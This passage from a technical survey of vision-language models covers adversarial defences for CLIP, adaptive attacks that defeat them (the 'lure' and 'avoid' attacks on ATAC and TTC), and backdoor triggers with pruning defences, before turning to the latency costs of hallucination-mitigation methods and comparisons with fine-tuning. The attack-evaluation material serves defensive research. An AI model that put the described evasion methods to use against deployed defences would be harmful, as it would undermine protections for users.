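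The next table gives each method's results from its designers' own tests at ε = 4/255. The tests use different datasets, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | Datasets, attack steps | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16, ten steps | 61.5 → 56.0 | 20.6 | Five gradient steps on suspect pictures |
| ATAC | 13, ten steps | 62.6 → 60.2 | 80.9 | Six encoder passes |
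| MAC | 10, 100 steps | 58.9 → 58.7 | 45.2 | Four gradient steps on two views |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12, ten steps | 66.5 → 65.4 | 61.0 | Four encoder passes, 14 if it intervenes |

Su and Balogh found that processing 1,000 images on one GPU took 3.6 seconds with CLIP alone, 18.4 with ATAC, 20.7 with TTC and 916 with the prompt-tuning defence R-TPT. Kim and Um, who processed images in batches on a faster machine, measured 0.06 seconds per image for CLIP, 0.08 for TTC and 0.14 for MAC.

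### Attacks that give away the answer

ATAC's robust accuracy is implausibly high. It classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly but only 60.2% of clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it classified 65.6% of attacked images correctly and 16.5% of clean ones, although an attack that degrades the image can't make the country easier to recognise.

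The extra information comes from the attacker. PGD uses the correct label to push the image away from it, so the attack contains information about that label. Rotating the image disrupts the attack, the correct label's score recovers more than the others, and ATAC amplifies that recovery. This works even on images that CLIP would misclassify without an attack.

Su and Balogh suspected this and tested it with attacks that reveal less. On six datasets, ATAC scored 81.4% against ordinary PGD, but 54.1% when the attack stopped as soon as CLIP made a mistake. It scored 37.5% when the attacker only pushed the vector away from its original position, without using the label, and 35.4% when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label.

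They point out that these scores still match or beat those of most rivals. But the rivals' scores come from ordinary PGD, under which R-TPT averages 32.6% on the same six datasets, so the advantage over R-TPT shrinks from 49 points to about three. R-TPT's performance against the other attacks is unknown.

Another of their experiments shows that the standard attack is far from the worst case. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 127.5/255, half the full range. That is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, in which case no defence could do better than guess. Yet ATAC's accuracy under the standard attack rose to 88.7%.

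ReACT-CLIP's results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Its robust accuracy was 58.5% at ε = 1/255 and 61.0% at ε = 4/255. An attacker with the larger budget can always use the weaker attack, so accuracy under the best available attack can't rise with ε. Malik, Aremu and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell apart from clean images, so the defence sometimes leaves them uncorrected. This explanation is sensible, but it also implies that an attacker can do better by keeping the change small.

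Their figures are less inflated than ATAC's in one respect, because they attacked only pictures that CLIP had classified correctly. The attack therefore couldn't reveal the correct label of a picture that CLIP had misclassified.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack searches for images that maximise the error of the whole procedure, including any added noise, rotations and thresholds, not just the error of unmodified CLIP.

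Most of the results above come from attackers who do not adapt to the defence. Malik, Aremu and colleagues report no adaptive attack in their main results, arguing that an attacker may have the public CLIP model without knowing what a user has added to it. That assumption is realistic for someone who publishes attacked images without a particular system in mind. It is weak for an attack on a specific system, because the code for TTC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP is public and an attacker could prepare for the common defences.

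Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC that approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step, but they give no results for it. They acknowledge discouraging earlier research on ordinary image classifiers, citing *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that specially designed attacks can circumvent such defences.

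Su and Balogh did run the tests, using two attacks against each method. The "lure" attack on ATAC lets the defence detect it but makes the correction lead to a wrong answer. The "avoid" attack tries to keep the correction from starting. The two attacks on TTC were similar. The table gives average robust accuracy on six datasets at ε = 4/255. These averages were calculated from the results for each dataset because the averages printed in the paper don't quite match those results.

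| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| ATAC | 79.7 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

The lure attack removed nine-tenths of ATAC's robust accuracy and almost all of TTC's. Judging by the percentages, the adaptive tests probably used about 240 pictures per dataset, which is enough to establish drops of this size. Su and Balogh consider it an advantage that ATAC takes longer to attack than TTC, but at 0.65 seconds per picture for ATAC and 0.15 for TTC, the extra time is unlikely to deter attackers.

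MAC held up better, falling from 45.2% to 17.5% under an attack designed for it. However, the attack ran the full defence only to check whether the image still fooled CLIP, and ignored the defence when computing how to change the pixels. An attack with more accurate gradients might do more damage, so 17.5% is best read as an upper limit.

A stronger attack is no substitute for one designed against the defence. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, left MAC at 47.4%, slightly higher than ordinary PGD did.

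### The comparison with fine-tuning

These papers all claim to beat adversarial fine-tuning, but they compare against the same few fine-tuned models. Su and Balogh, and also Kim and Um, reuse Xing and colleagues' figures. *ReACT-CLIP* seems to use the same models, since its clean accuracies for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE are within 0.03 points of the averages for Xing and colleagues' versions on the same 12 datasets. If so, *ReACT-CLIP* tests models trained at ε = 1/255 against attacks of up to 16/255.

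This is a weak form of adversarial training because TinyImageNet is small and the attack used in training at ε = 1/255 takes only two steps, each as large as the whole budget. Training against stronger attacks raised TeCoA's accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 6.5% to 10.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy by almost five points. None of the four comparisons includes an encoder adversarially trained on a large dataset, so they can't show how well the best training-based defences would do.

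The averages also cover only datasets that were not used in training. On TinyImageNet, the training dataset, TeCoA reached 48.6% under weak attack, against 20.6% for TTC. Fine-tuning worked well on images like those in the training data, but the protection carried over poorly to other kinds. A developer who can fine-tune on images like those the system will receive should expect a better result than the averages suggest.

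Test-time defences can be compared more fairly with fine-tuned encoders when the attacks on them are adaptive, because an ordinary attack on a fine-tuned encoder already uses full knowledge of the defence. The next table makes this comparison on the six datasets from Su and Balogh's adaptive tests. The fine-tuned models were trained at ε = 4/255, and the results for TTC and ATAC are those under the more damaging of the two attacks.

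| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 60.3 | about 0 |
| TTC | 54.7 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | 57.3 | 7.7 |
| TeCoA | 32.5 | 6.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | 7.6 |
| FARE | 43.8 | 3.3 |

ATAC loses its lead of more than 70 points in robust accuracy and is level with PMG-AFT, while TTC falls behind all three trained defences. ATAC keeps a large advantage on clean images, which matters more to many users than a few points of robustness. MAC may be ahead on both clean and robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 17.5%, compared with about 6% for PMG-AFT on nine of the same ten datasets, but a better adaptive attack could lower MAC's figure and remove its lead.

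All of these figures are for CLIP used as a classifier. ATAC and ReACT-CLIP correct only CLIP's single vector for the whole picture, so they would have to be redesigned to protect the patch vectors that LLaVA takes as input. TTC and MAC change the pixels, so a developer could pass the altered picture to any model, but these experiments don't show whether the written answers would improve.

### Attention and backdoors

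Some defences act on attention instead. Function-word de-attention, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reduces the influence of words such as "the" and "of" on how a model relates text to a picture. It is training-free only if a developer can add it to an already trained model. If the model needs fine-tuning with the change in place, it should be compared with a model that had the same fine-tuning without the change.

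A backdoor needs a different defence because the fault is in the weights, and the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new change for each image. TTC and ATAC detect traces of this per-image calculation, so there is no particular reason to expect them to detect a trigger.

CleanSight looks for the trigger's effect on attention and prunes the visual tokens that draw attention to the trigger, so the language model answers without them. The usual alternative is to retrain the model, which tries to remove the backdoor itself but requires computing power and data that the attacker hasn't touched.

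Pruning avoids both drawbacks, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the defence has to catch the trigger every time it appears. It works best when the trigger covers only a few patches, such as a small square in a corner. If the attacker spreads a faint pattern across the image, removing every affected token would remove the whole image.

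## Latency, memory and other running costs

A training-free intervention saves training compute, but it can slow down every answer the model gives. In published tests, methods that run the model twice roughly double the time per token, while most methods that steer hidden states or edit attention add less than 10%. These tests mostly use LLaVA-1.5 and seem to time one request at a time, so they may understate the slowdown on a busy server or in a model that relies on fast attention software.

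### What each kind of change should cost

Time to first token covers the image encoding and prefill, and time per output token covers each decoding step after that. An answer of $n$ tokens takes

$$T = T_{\text{first}} + (n-1)\,T_{\text{token}}$$

Only the first term matters for a one-word answer, while the second makes up nearly all of the total for a long caption. Throughput is the number of tokens a machine produces per second, for one user or for many at once. Peak memory determines which graphics cards (GPUs) can run the model.

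To decode one token, the GPU must read nearly all of the model's weights from its memory. For the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is about 13.5 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 13.5 milliseconds. The cached keys and values of the image add only 300 megabytes, or about 2%. For a single user, the time an intervention adds during decoding therefore depends mainly on how much extra weight data the GPU must read.

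VCD runs the model a second time on a noisy copy of the image. This second run reads all the model's weights again, which doubles the time if the runs are sequential. A GPU can avoid this by processing the clean and noisy images as a batch of two, reading the weights once for both. Measured costs are close to double, so the existing code probably runs them in sequence.

*ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a newer contrastive method, avoids the second run. It picks one layer and compares how widely each attention head spreads its attention over the text and over the image. It silences the heads whose text-to-image ratio of these spreads is below the layer's average, then recomputes the layer's attention output. This output skips to the last layer, where it produces a second set of word scores that leans more on the text. ONLY subtracts these scores from the normal ones when the two sets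 differ a lot, and adds them when they are similar. The extra work involves one attention output matrix, the last layer's feed-forward network and the final output step. In a 7B LLaVA, these hold about 280 million weights, or 4% of the language model, so decoding should take roughly 4% longer, though Wan and colleagues measured 7%.

Steering should add even less overhead. Adding one vector of 4,096 numbers after each of 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions per token, while the model performs about 7 billion multiplications. Editing the weights, or changing the cache between prefill and decoding, should add no overhead to later steps.

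### Measured costs

The table gives time relative to the unmodified model in four tests, each run by the designers of the method named at the top of the column. The PTI column shows the LLaVA-1.5 results from *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. The results for RVSD, a method that drops visual tokens, come from *RVSD* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

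| | Test of ONLY | Test of PTI | Test of CAI | Test of RVSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed | Whole answer | Per token | Per token after the first | Per token |
| Task | Captions, up to 128 tokens | Captions, up to 512 tokens | Yes/no questions | – |
| GPU | RTX 6000 Ada | RTX 4090 | – | – |
| Unmodified model | 3.47 s | 19.5 ms | 36.0 ms | 61.9 ms |
| VCD | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 2.13 |
| M3ID (contrastive) | 2.03 | – | – | 2.14 |
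| AvisC (contrastive) | – | – | – | 2.80 |
| PAI, with its contrastive step | – | 1.93 | – | – |
| OPERA | 7.12 | – | 1.9 | – |
| HALC | 6.52 | – | – | – |
| Woodpecker | 3.08 | – | – | – |
| VISTA (steering) | – | 1.34 | – | – |
| VTI (steering) | – | 1.07 | – | 1.09 |
| The designers' own method | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Contrastive methods that run the model twice take about as long as two runs would suggest. PAI's second run omits the image but is hardly faster than VCD's, because the GPU still has to read the model's weights. On Qwen-VL-Chat, PAI took 42.1 milliseconds per token and VCD took 41.1. PAI would be much faster if it only edited the attention weights, so its latency here doesn't apply to the caption results it achieved without the contrastive step.

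OPERA, HALC and Woodpecker need much more computation than a second run of the model. OPERA works on several partial captions at once and sometimes goes back to rewrite one. HALC compares the model's predictions for different crops of the picture, and Woodpecker uses other models to check the finished answer. OPERA and HALC each took more than 22 seconds per caption. All three methods raised peak memory from 14.9 to more than 22 gigabytes, which is too much for many graphics cards that could run the unmodified model.

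VTI's overhead was small, at 6% to 8% across the three models in the PTI test, but that is much more than vector addition alone would explain. The code is probably the cause, since a GPU loses time whenever it starts a small separate operation, and VTI needs at least one in every layer. A developer could avoid most of this delay by building the fixed vector into each layer as a constant. Not every steering method has such low overhead. VISTA also steers hidden states, and its overhead was 34% to 64% depending on the model.

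PTI, which changes the cache once, took 19.58 milliseconds per token on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 19.52 for the unmodified model. It added 0.3 milliseconds per token on the other two models. Decoding uses the same computation after the edit as before, so these small differences may be noise. PTI can also shorten captions, which would raise the average time per token if that average includes prefill, because the fixed prefill time is spread over fewer tokens.

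CAI increased the time to first token from 99.8 to 102.2 milliseconds and the time per later token from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds. The slowest method in that test was VDGD, which has the model describe the picture and then adds the description to the prompt. It took 3.8 times as long to produce the first token and 9.5 times as long for each later one, and accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions fell from 79.0% to 65.8%.

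Zhao and colleagues found that VGA increased time to first token by 4.4% on AMBER and time per output token by 6.0% on captions, both with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first increase is easier to explain. VGA applies the model's final output step to all 576 visual tokens, which takes about 75 billion multiplications, or just under 2% of the computation in prefill. It also splits prefill into two parts, because it must finish processing the image before it can guide the question's attention. For yes/no questions, a developer would also have to run Stanza, a separate language tool that extracts the object's name from the question.

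An intervention that adds little running time is only useful if it beats alternatives that add none. ONLY lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 55.0% to 49.8%, but its baseline was sampling. In Bendre and colleagues' test, greedy decoding alone reduced the same model's CHAIR-S by more, with no added running time. ONLY also raised F1 on POPE's random COCO questions from 83.4 to 89.1, but the score that LLaVA-1.5's developers reported without any intervention was already about two-thirds of the way between those figures. Most of ONLY's gain may therefore be available without its 7% increase in running time.

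### Why VCD's cost varies between papers

VCD's multiplier ranges from 1.99 to 2.7, partly because each group timed different things. In the RVSD test, VCD multiplied the time to first token by 1.83, although it exactly doubled the computation, probably because some of the work before the first token, such as preparing the prompt, happens only once. With the formula above, VCD would take 1.83 times as long as the unmodified model for a one-token answer and 2.11 times as long for a 100-token answer.

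The multiplier of 2.7 in the test of CAI comes from yes/no questions, whose answers have very few tokens to average over. In the same test, VCD's multiplier for the first token was only 1.6. If a typical answer was one word followed by an end marker, the whole answer took about 136 milliseconds without VCD and 257 with it, a ratio of 1.89. This ratio is close to the other results, which suggests that part of VCD's second prefill was counted in the time for the next token. This can easily happen because a GPU works through a queue of operations, and a timer that doesn't wait for the queue to empty counts the remaining work in the next step.

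Answer length also explains the much larger disagreement between measurements of OPERA, which took 7.12 times as long as the baseline on captions and 1.9 times as long per token on yes/no questions. OPERA takes extra time when it goes back to rewrite earlier text, and a one-word answer has no earlier text to rewrite.

Timing whole answers can also be misleading, because some methods change how much the model writes. In Liu and colleagues' caption test on LLaVA-1.5, VTI shortened the average caption from 93.4 to 66.7. If the number of tokens fell in proportion, a caption with VTI would take about a fifth less time to decode, even though each token takes 9% longer. The shorter captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture (recall fell from 77.3% to 66.6%). Time per token is therefore a better measure of how much a method slows decoding, and time per answer should be reported with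 answer length.

### Dropping visual tokens

Most interventions add computation, but removing visual tokens reduces it. However, a removed token may be needed later. Liu and colleagues report that with VASparse, an earlier method, hallucination rises considerably as the answer gets longer, and they attribute this to the visual details it permanently discards.

RVSD sets tokens aside instead of deleting them. At each step it finds the words with the largest hidden states and adds up the attention they give to each visual token in a chosen set of layers. It smooths these totals over time, keeps the highest-scoring visual tokens active and moves the rest to a reserve. While the model computes the next word, RVSD also reads out a provisional prediction from several intermediate layers and measures how uncertain each one is:

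$$u = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \log p_n$$

Here $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_n$ is the provisional probability of word $n$, so $u$ is 0 when one word has all the probability and 1 when every word is equally likely. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, RVSD searches the reserve for the tokens that best match the current hidden state and mixes their content into that state. It does this at most once per output token.

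RVSD reduced computation by 15.6%, peak memory by 2.2%, and the time to first token from 243.8 to 194.6 milliseconds. Time per output token hardly changed, at 62.0 milliseconds against 61.9. With these timings, the total saving is 20% on a one-token answer but less than 1% on a 100-token caption. Decoding doesn't speed up because the image makes up little of the data the GPU reads. Even removing every visual token would save only about 2% for a single user.

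It is more surprising that the uncertainty check adds no time. In a 7B LLaVA, reading out a prediction from one layer uses an output matrix of about 260 megabytes, or 2% of the weights, so checking ten layers would add about 19% to what the GPU reads at every step. RVSD may check fewer layers, or the GPU in this test may have spent much of its time waiting for other parts of the software and done the extra work in the gaps. The second explanation is consistent with the baseline of 61.9 milliseconds per token, which is more than three times the figure for LLaVA-1.5 in the PTI test. The check might add time on a faster system.

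The accuracy results again use sampling as the baseline. On the COCO part of POPE, RVSD raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 80.5% to 86.2%, less than one point above what the critics of contrastive decoding got from greedy decoding alone. The caption results are better. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 52.8% to 38.4%, well below what greedy decoding usually achieves, while recall fell by about three points. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-S fell from 35.8% to 26.2% and recall rose by about four points. The Qwen-VL result is not very informative because its captions had an average length of about five.

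### Methods that need the attention map

Comparisons with an unmodified model can leave out one cost. The simplest way to compute attention is to write the complete table of weights to the GPU's memory, then read it back to combine the values. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, gets the same result without ever storing the table. It reads the keys and values in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far $m$, the sum of the exponentials $\ell$, and the weighted sum of the values $o$. A new block with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$ updates them as follows:

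$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, the output is $o/\ell$. The individual weights exist only briefly in the chip's fast memory.

FlashAttention does not store the full matrix of attention weights, so an intervention that needs to read or rewrite those weights cannot use it. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes many attention-based methods incompatible with FlashAttention, which most applications prefer. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, raise the same objection to methods that use attention maps to decide which visual tokens to remove. Using such a method may require switching the affected layers back to a slower attention implementation, which adds to the time taken by the method's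 own computation.

The slowdown depends on the length of the input. With 32 heads at 16-bit precision, the attention table takes up about 26 megabytes per layer for a prompt of 640 tokens, typical of LLaVA-1.5, and about a gigabyte per layer for 4,000 tokens, which a newer model may use for a single detailed picture. Decoding handles only one new query at a time, so the table shrinks to one row per head and the slowdown nearly disappears. A method like ACG, which corrects only the newest token, could use FlashAttention for most of prefill. A method that edits how every word of the question attends to the image loses more of FlashAttention's benefit, although an edit to layers 9–14 affects only six of LLaVA's 32 layers.

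The choice of baseline can hide this slowdown. Suppose prefill takes 100 milliseconds with ordinary attention and 60 with FlashAttention, and a method that needs the attention map takes 105. The method adds 5% to the time with ordinary attention, but 75% for a developer whose system already uses FlashAttention. A fair comparison runs the unmodified model on the fastest software that supports it. Even then, tests on LLaVA-1.5 with one short prompt would understate the slowdown, because the attention maps are small.

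Some attention edits don't need the map at all. VGA adds its own map of the patches, $G$, on top of the original attention weights. If $V$ stands for the patches' values and $z$ for the normal attention output, the new output is

$$\hat z = z + \beta\, G V$$

FlashAttention can compute the attention output $z$ as usual, and VGA adds the second term afterwards. Zhao and colleagues designed VGA to work this way. The factor that weakens the guidance in some heads also uses only the attention outputs.

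A method that multiplies all visual weights by the same number could also avoid the attention map. It would run FlashAttention separately over the image and the text and keep the sum $\ell$ from each run. The two sums give the image's share of the attention, which is enough to combine the two outputs in new proportions. ACG's correction depends on the same quantities. This shortcut doesn't work for methods that rank patches or heads by their attention, such as VisFlow and RVSD, or for detectors like the one in HALMES, which records how widely attention spreads. ONLY also needs the attention weights, but in just one layer.

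Hao and colleagues propose using the image encoder's output to decide which visual tokens to remove. They divide the size of each of a token's features by the total to get shares $p_j$, then score the token as $-\log \sum_j p_j^2$. A token with four equal active features scores $\log 4$, about 1.39, and a token with one active feature scores 0. They keep the highest-scoring tokens, on the theory that these carry more information. To avoid keeping many similar tokens, they sort the rest by how much the encoder's last feed-forward network changes each one's direction, then take tokens at regular intervals along the list. The computation needed for scoring grows linearly with the number of tokens, whereas comparing every pair would make it grow quadratically.

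VTI, CAI, PTI and Nullu are compatible with FlashAttention because steering hidden states, changing the cache and editing the weights do not alter how attention is computed.

### Many users at once

The tests above provide little evidence about performance on a server that handles many requests at once. The throughput figures in the PTI test are the reciprocals of the latencies (for example, 51.2 tokens per second for 19.52 milliseconds per token), so they provide no additional information about batching.

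In a batch, the GPU reads the weights once for all requests, but every request needs its own cache. With a 576-token image, a 60-token prompt and a 128-token answer, LLaVA-1.5-7B needs about 400 megabytes of cache per request. A 48-gigabyte card that holds the model has room for about 80 such requests. VCD needs a second cache for the noisy image, so the number falls to about 40. In Wan and colleagues' test, VCD raised peak memory by only 5%, because the test ran a single request and the weights made up most of the total.

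For the same reason, removing visual tokens is more valuable in larger batches. Permanently discarding half of them would reduce the data the GPU reads per decoding step by about 1% for one request and by about a quarter for a batch of 80.

Methods that act only on some tokens are harder to run in batches. If RVSD retrieves visual tokens for one request, or a detector such as HALMES switches on VCD for one caption, the other requests in the batch either wait or run separately. A fixed steering vector avoids this problem because the same vector is added for every request.

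Serving software often saves the cache for a repeated prompt or picture and reuses it for later requests. PTI changes that cache, so the software has to keep edited and unedited versions apart. Research code usually modifies one implementation of a model, and a developer may need to rewrite it for a server that uses different attention code. Weight edits are the easiest to deploy because they produce an ordinary set of weights that any compatible software can load.

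### Setup for each model, and access to it

Most methods need some work whenever the model changes. PTI's calibration takes four prefill runs for each of its 100 examples, which is less than two minutes at a tenth to a quarter of a second per run. Choosing the strength of the intervention takes much longer. Captioning 500 pictures takes about 29 minutes at the 3.47 seconds per caption measured for LLaVA-1.5 in the ONLY test. Testing all 25 combinations of five key strengths and five value strengths would therefore take about 12 hours, although a developer could shorten this by using fewer pictures or processing them in batches.

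Methods without calibration data also have settings that differ between models. Wan and colleagues set the threshold between adding and subtracting scores to 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.4 for the other two models. VGA starts at layer 2 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 0 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-VL. Vectors for the hidden states or the cache fit only models with matching dimensions. PTI's vectors could therefore be swapped between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, but not with the third model in that study. A developer who replaces the model every few months would have to repeat the calibration and the tests for side effects each time.

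Attention edits, steering and cache edits require access to the model's internal computation, and weight edits require the weights. VCD requires the scores for every candidate word at each step, from both runs. Users of a closed model usually send a picture and a prompt through a company's interface and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely words. They can crop or blur the picture, or add noise to it, before sending it, but only the company that runs the model can use the other methods.

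## Gains compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds no running time, but the developer has to pay for training first. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning or training-free interventions reduce hallucination more, because many papers test one approach and take the figures for the other from earlier work.

The best training-free methods and the best fine-tuning methods both cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object by more than half. Some fine-tuning methods also have much larger gains on newer models, although the groups that developed these methods ran the tests. On yes/no questions, neither approach has shown a clear advantage over greedy decoding with no intervention.

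### A comparison on one base model

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, compared training-free and trained methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their own method, SHIELD, mainly changes the visual tokens before the language model reads them. It first has the unmodified model write a caption, which CLIP's text encoder converts into vectors. SHIELD finds the caption vector most similar to each visual token $x_i$, scales these similarities to weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and computes

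$$x_i' = (1+w_i)\,x_i - b_i$$

A patch that matches a word in the caption can therefore count up to twice as much. The term $b_i$ is the encoder's average output at that position for 32 images of random noise. Subtracting it should remove objects that the encoder detects regardless of the image. Given pure noise, LLaVA-1.5 answered that a person was present in all ten trials, but it answered "Yes" at most 30% of the time for 13 of the 14 other objects listed.

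SHIELD also has a contrastive step. It searches for a change to the pixels that makes CLIP's vector for the picture as different as possible from its vector for the caption, then subtracts the scores the model gives for the altered picture. The search uses gradients but does not change the model's weights.

The table shows the results in percent for captions of up to 512 tokens.

| Method | Trained? | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
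|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 48.8 | 14.2 |
| VCD | No | 46.8 | 13.2 |
| OPERA | No | 44.8 | 12.8 |
| SID | No | 44.2 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Yes | 43.6 | 10.5 |
| CCA-LLaVA | Yes | 43.0 | 11.5 |
| Less is More | Yes | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| MCA-LLaVA | Yes | 38.0 | 10.9 |
| SHIELD | No | 36.6 | 10.3 |

LLaVA-RLHF learned from human preferences. CCA-LLaVA and MCA-LLaVA change the attention pattern for visual tokens, which requires retraining. Less is More trains the model to end its captions in time.

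SHIELD's lead over MCA-LLaVA is seven captions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues also tried 14 other settings, apparently on the same test, and these averaged 38.8%, slightly worse than MCA-LLaVA.

Most of SHIELD's improvement came from changing the visual tokens. CHAIR-S was 46.4% with only the contrastive step and its plausibility constraint, and changing the tokens lowered it by almost ten more points. SHIELD took 7.34 seconds per caption, compared with 2.59 for the unmodified model and 4.89 for VCD. Much of the extra time was spent on the attack used in the contrastive step, so a version without that step might keep most of the benefit at about 4.7 seconds per caption.

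### Preference training on the model's own captions

The table above leaves out the strongest trained methods. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, list several of them alongside their own, APASI, which uses DPO. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ to the same prompt, DPO maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

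Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed earlier copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training widens the gap between the two answers relative to the earlier copy.

APASI makes these pairs from the model's own captions, whereas developers usually get them from human annotators or a stronger model. The original caption is the better answer, although it may contain mistakes. To make the worse one, APASI replaces about a fifth of the sentences with invented ones. For a picture of a dining table, it might choose a chair, because chairs often appear with tables in the model's captions and this caption doesn't mention one. It then writes "A chair appears" and has the model finish the sentence without the picture. APASI replaces later sentences more often than earlier ones, because real hallucinations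 tend to come late in a caption.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one round of training on 23,000 examples lowered CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 38.1%. Three rounds, with new pairs each time, lowered it to 31.7%, and a single round on 130,000 examples lowered it to 23.2%.

The result depends heavily on how APASI builds the worse captions. With random objects instead of objects likely to appear together, CHAIR-S fell only to 44.4%. When Lu and colleagues left out the opening phrase that names the object, CHAIR-S rose to 66.7%, far above the unmodified model's score, probably because many of the "worse" captions were no longer worse.

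VCD, OPERA and Less is More appear in both papers' tables, and each method's two scores differ by at most 3.4 points. RLAIF-V, a preference-training method that uses open models as judges, reached 20.8% in Lu and colleagues' table. Differences in set-up alone can't explain the gap between that and SHIELD's 36.6%. But SHIELD isn't the strongest training-free method, as the next table shows for LLaVA-1.5.

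| Method | Kind | CHAIR-S, before → after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTI | Cache edit | 47.4 → 15.4 | 68% |
| ACG | Attention edit | 56.2 → 21 | 63% |
| RLAIF-V | Preference training | 51.0 → 20.8 | 59% |
| APASI, 130,000 examples | Preference training | 51.0 → 23.2 | 55% |
| CSR | Preference training | 51.0 → 28.0 | 45% |
| VGA | Attention edit | 52.2 → 29.8 | 43% |
| POVID | Preference training | 51.0 → 33.6 | 34% |
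| SHIELD | Visual tokens and contrastive decoding | 48.8 → 36.6 | 25% |

On this model, then, training has no obvious advantage. The order within the table means little, because the figures come from different tests.

### Why CHAIR scores can't be pooled

The unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR-S anywhere from about 20% to 57%, depending on who measures it.

| Test | Decoding | Length limit in tokens | CHAIR-S, unmodified |
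|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Greedy | 64 | 20.8 |
| *The Mirage of Performance Gains* | Greedy | – | 21.6 |
| *Focus Matters* | Greedy | – | 45.0 |
| SHIELD | Sampling | 512 | 48.8 |
| Bendre and colleagues | Greedy | – | 50.0 |
| VGA | Greedy | 512 | 52.2 |
| Bendre and colleagues | Sampling | – | 57.4 |

Caption length has the largest effect. Suppose that each object a model mentions has a probability $p$ of being invented, independently of the others. A caption that mentions $k$ objects then contains at least one invention with probability

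$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 10%, that is 27% for three objects and 52% for seven. Real captions are probably worse than this formula suggests, because hallucinations become more common later in a caption. In the tests of REVIS, raising the token limit from 64 to 512 more than doubled the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score.

Caption length also affects how large an improvement looks. If a method lowers $p$ from 10% to 5%, CHAIR-S falls by 13 points for captions with three objects and by 22 points for captions with seven. The relative reductions are closer, at 47% and 42%.

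Sampling added about seven points in Bendre and colleagues' test. Scores will also often differ by three points, and occasionally by six, when two groups test the same model on different random sets of 500 pictures. Methods in the same paper are usually tested on the same pictures, which makes comparisons between them more precise.

### Yes/no questions

INFUSE is a fine-tuning method that Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*. They argue that a model hallucinates partly because small changes to a picture move its internal vectors too much. Steering methods such as VTI try to correct this each time the model answers, whereas INFUSE trains the model to keep its vectors more stable.

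In its first stage, INFUSE makes 100 copies of each training picture with 97% of the patches hidden, averages the copies' vectors after the projector, and pulls the full picture's vector towards this average. This stage also pulls the vector for the model's own answer towards the vector for a human-corrected answer and away from the vectors for hallucinated answers. The second stage matches pictures with their correct answers and adds ordinary training on those answers. INFUSE updates only the projector and LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices) in the last four layers of the language model.

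Sarker and colleagues prove that the average of $K$ copies approaches its expected value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$. But that expected value is the mean over nearly blank pictures, since each copy in LLaVA-1.5 would show only about 17 of the 576 patches. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the expected value is a good summary of the full picture.

On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.56% with INFUSE, compared with 82.57% for VTI, 80.88% for OPERA and 77.31% for VCD. But Sarker and colleagues took the scores for the three inference-time methods from earlier papers and tested INFUSE with greedy decoding. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6% on the same type of question with greedy decoding. INFUSE's lead over VTI therefore isn't evidence that training helped on POPE.

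*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares VCD, DPO and a hybrid of the two, DCD, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. DCD trains a second copy of the projector to make hallucinated answers more likely. When the model answers a question, the output of this "negative" projector replaces VCD's noisy picture in the impaired run. DCD can also train the normal projector on correct answers.

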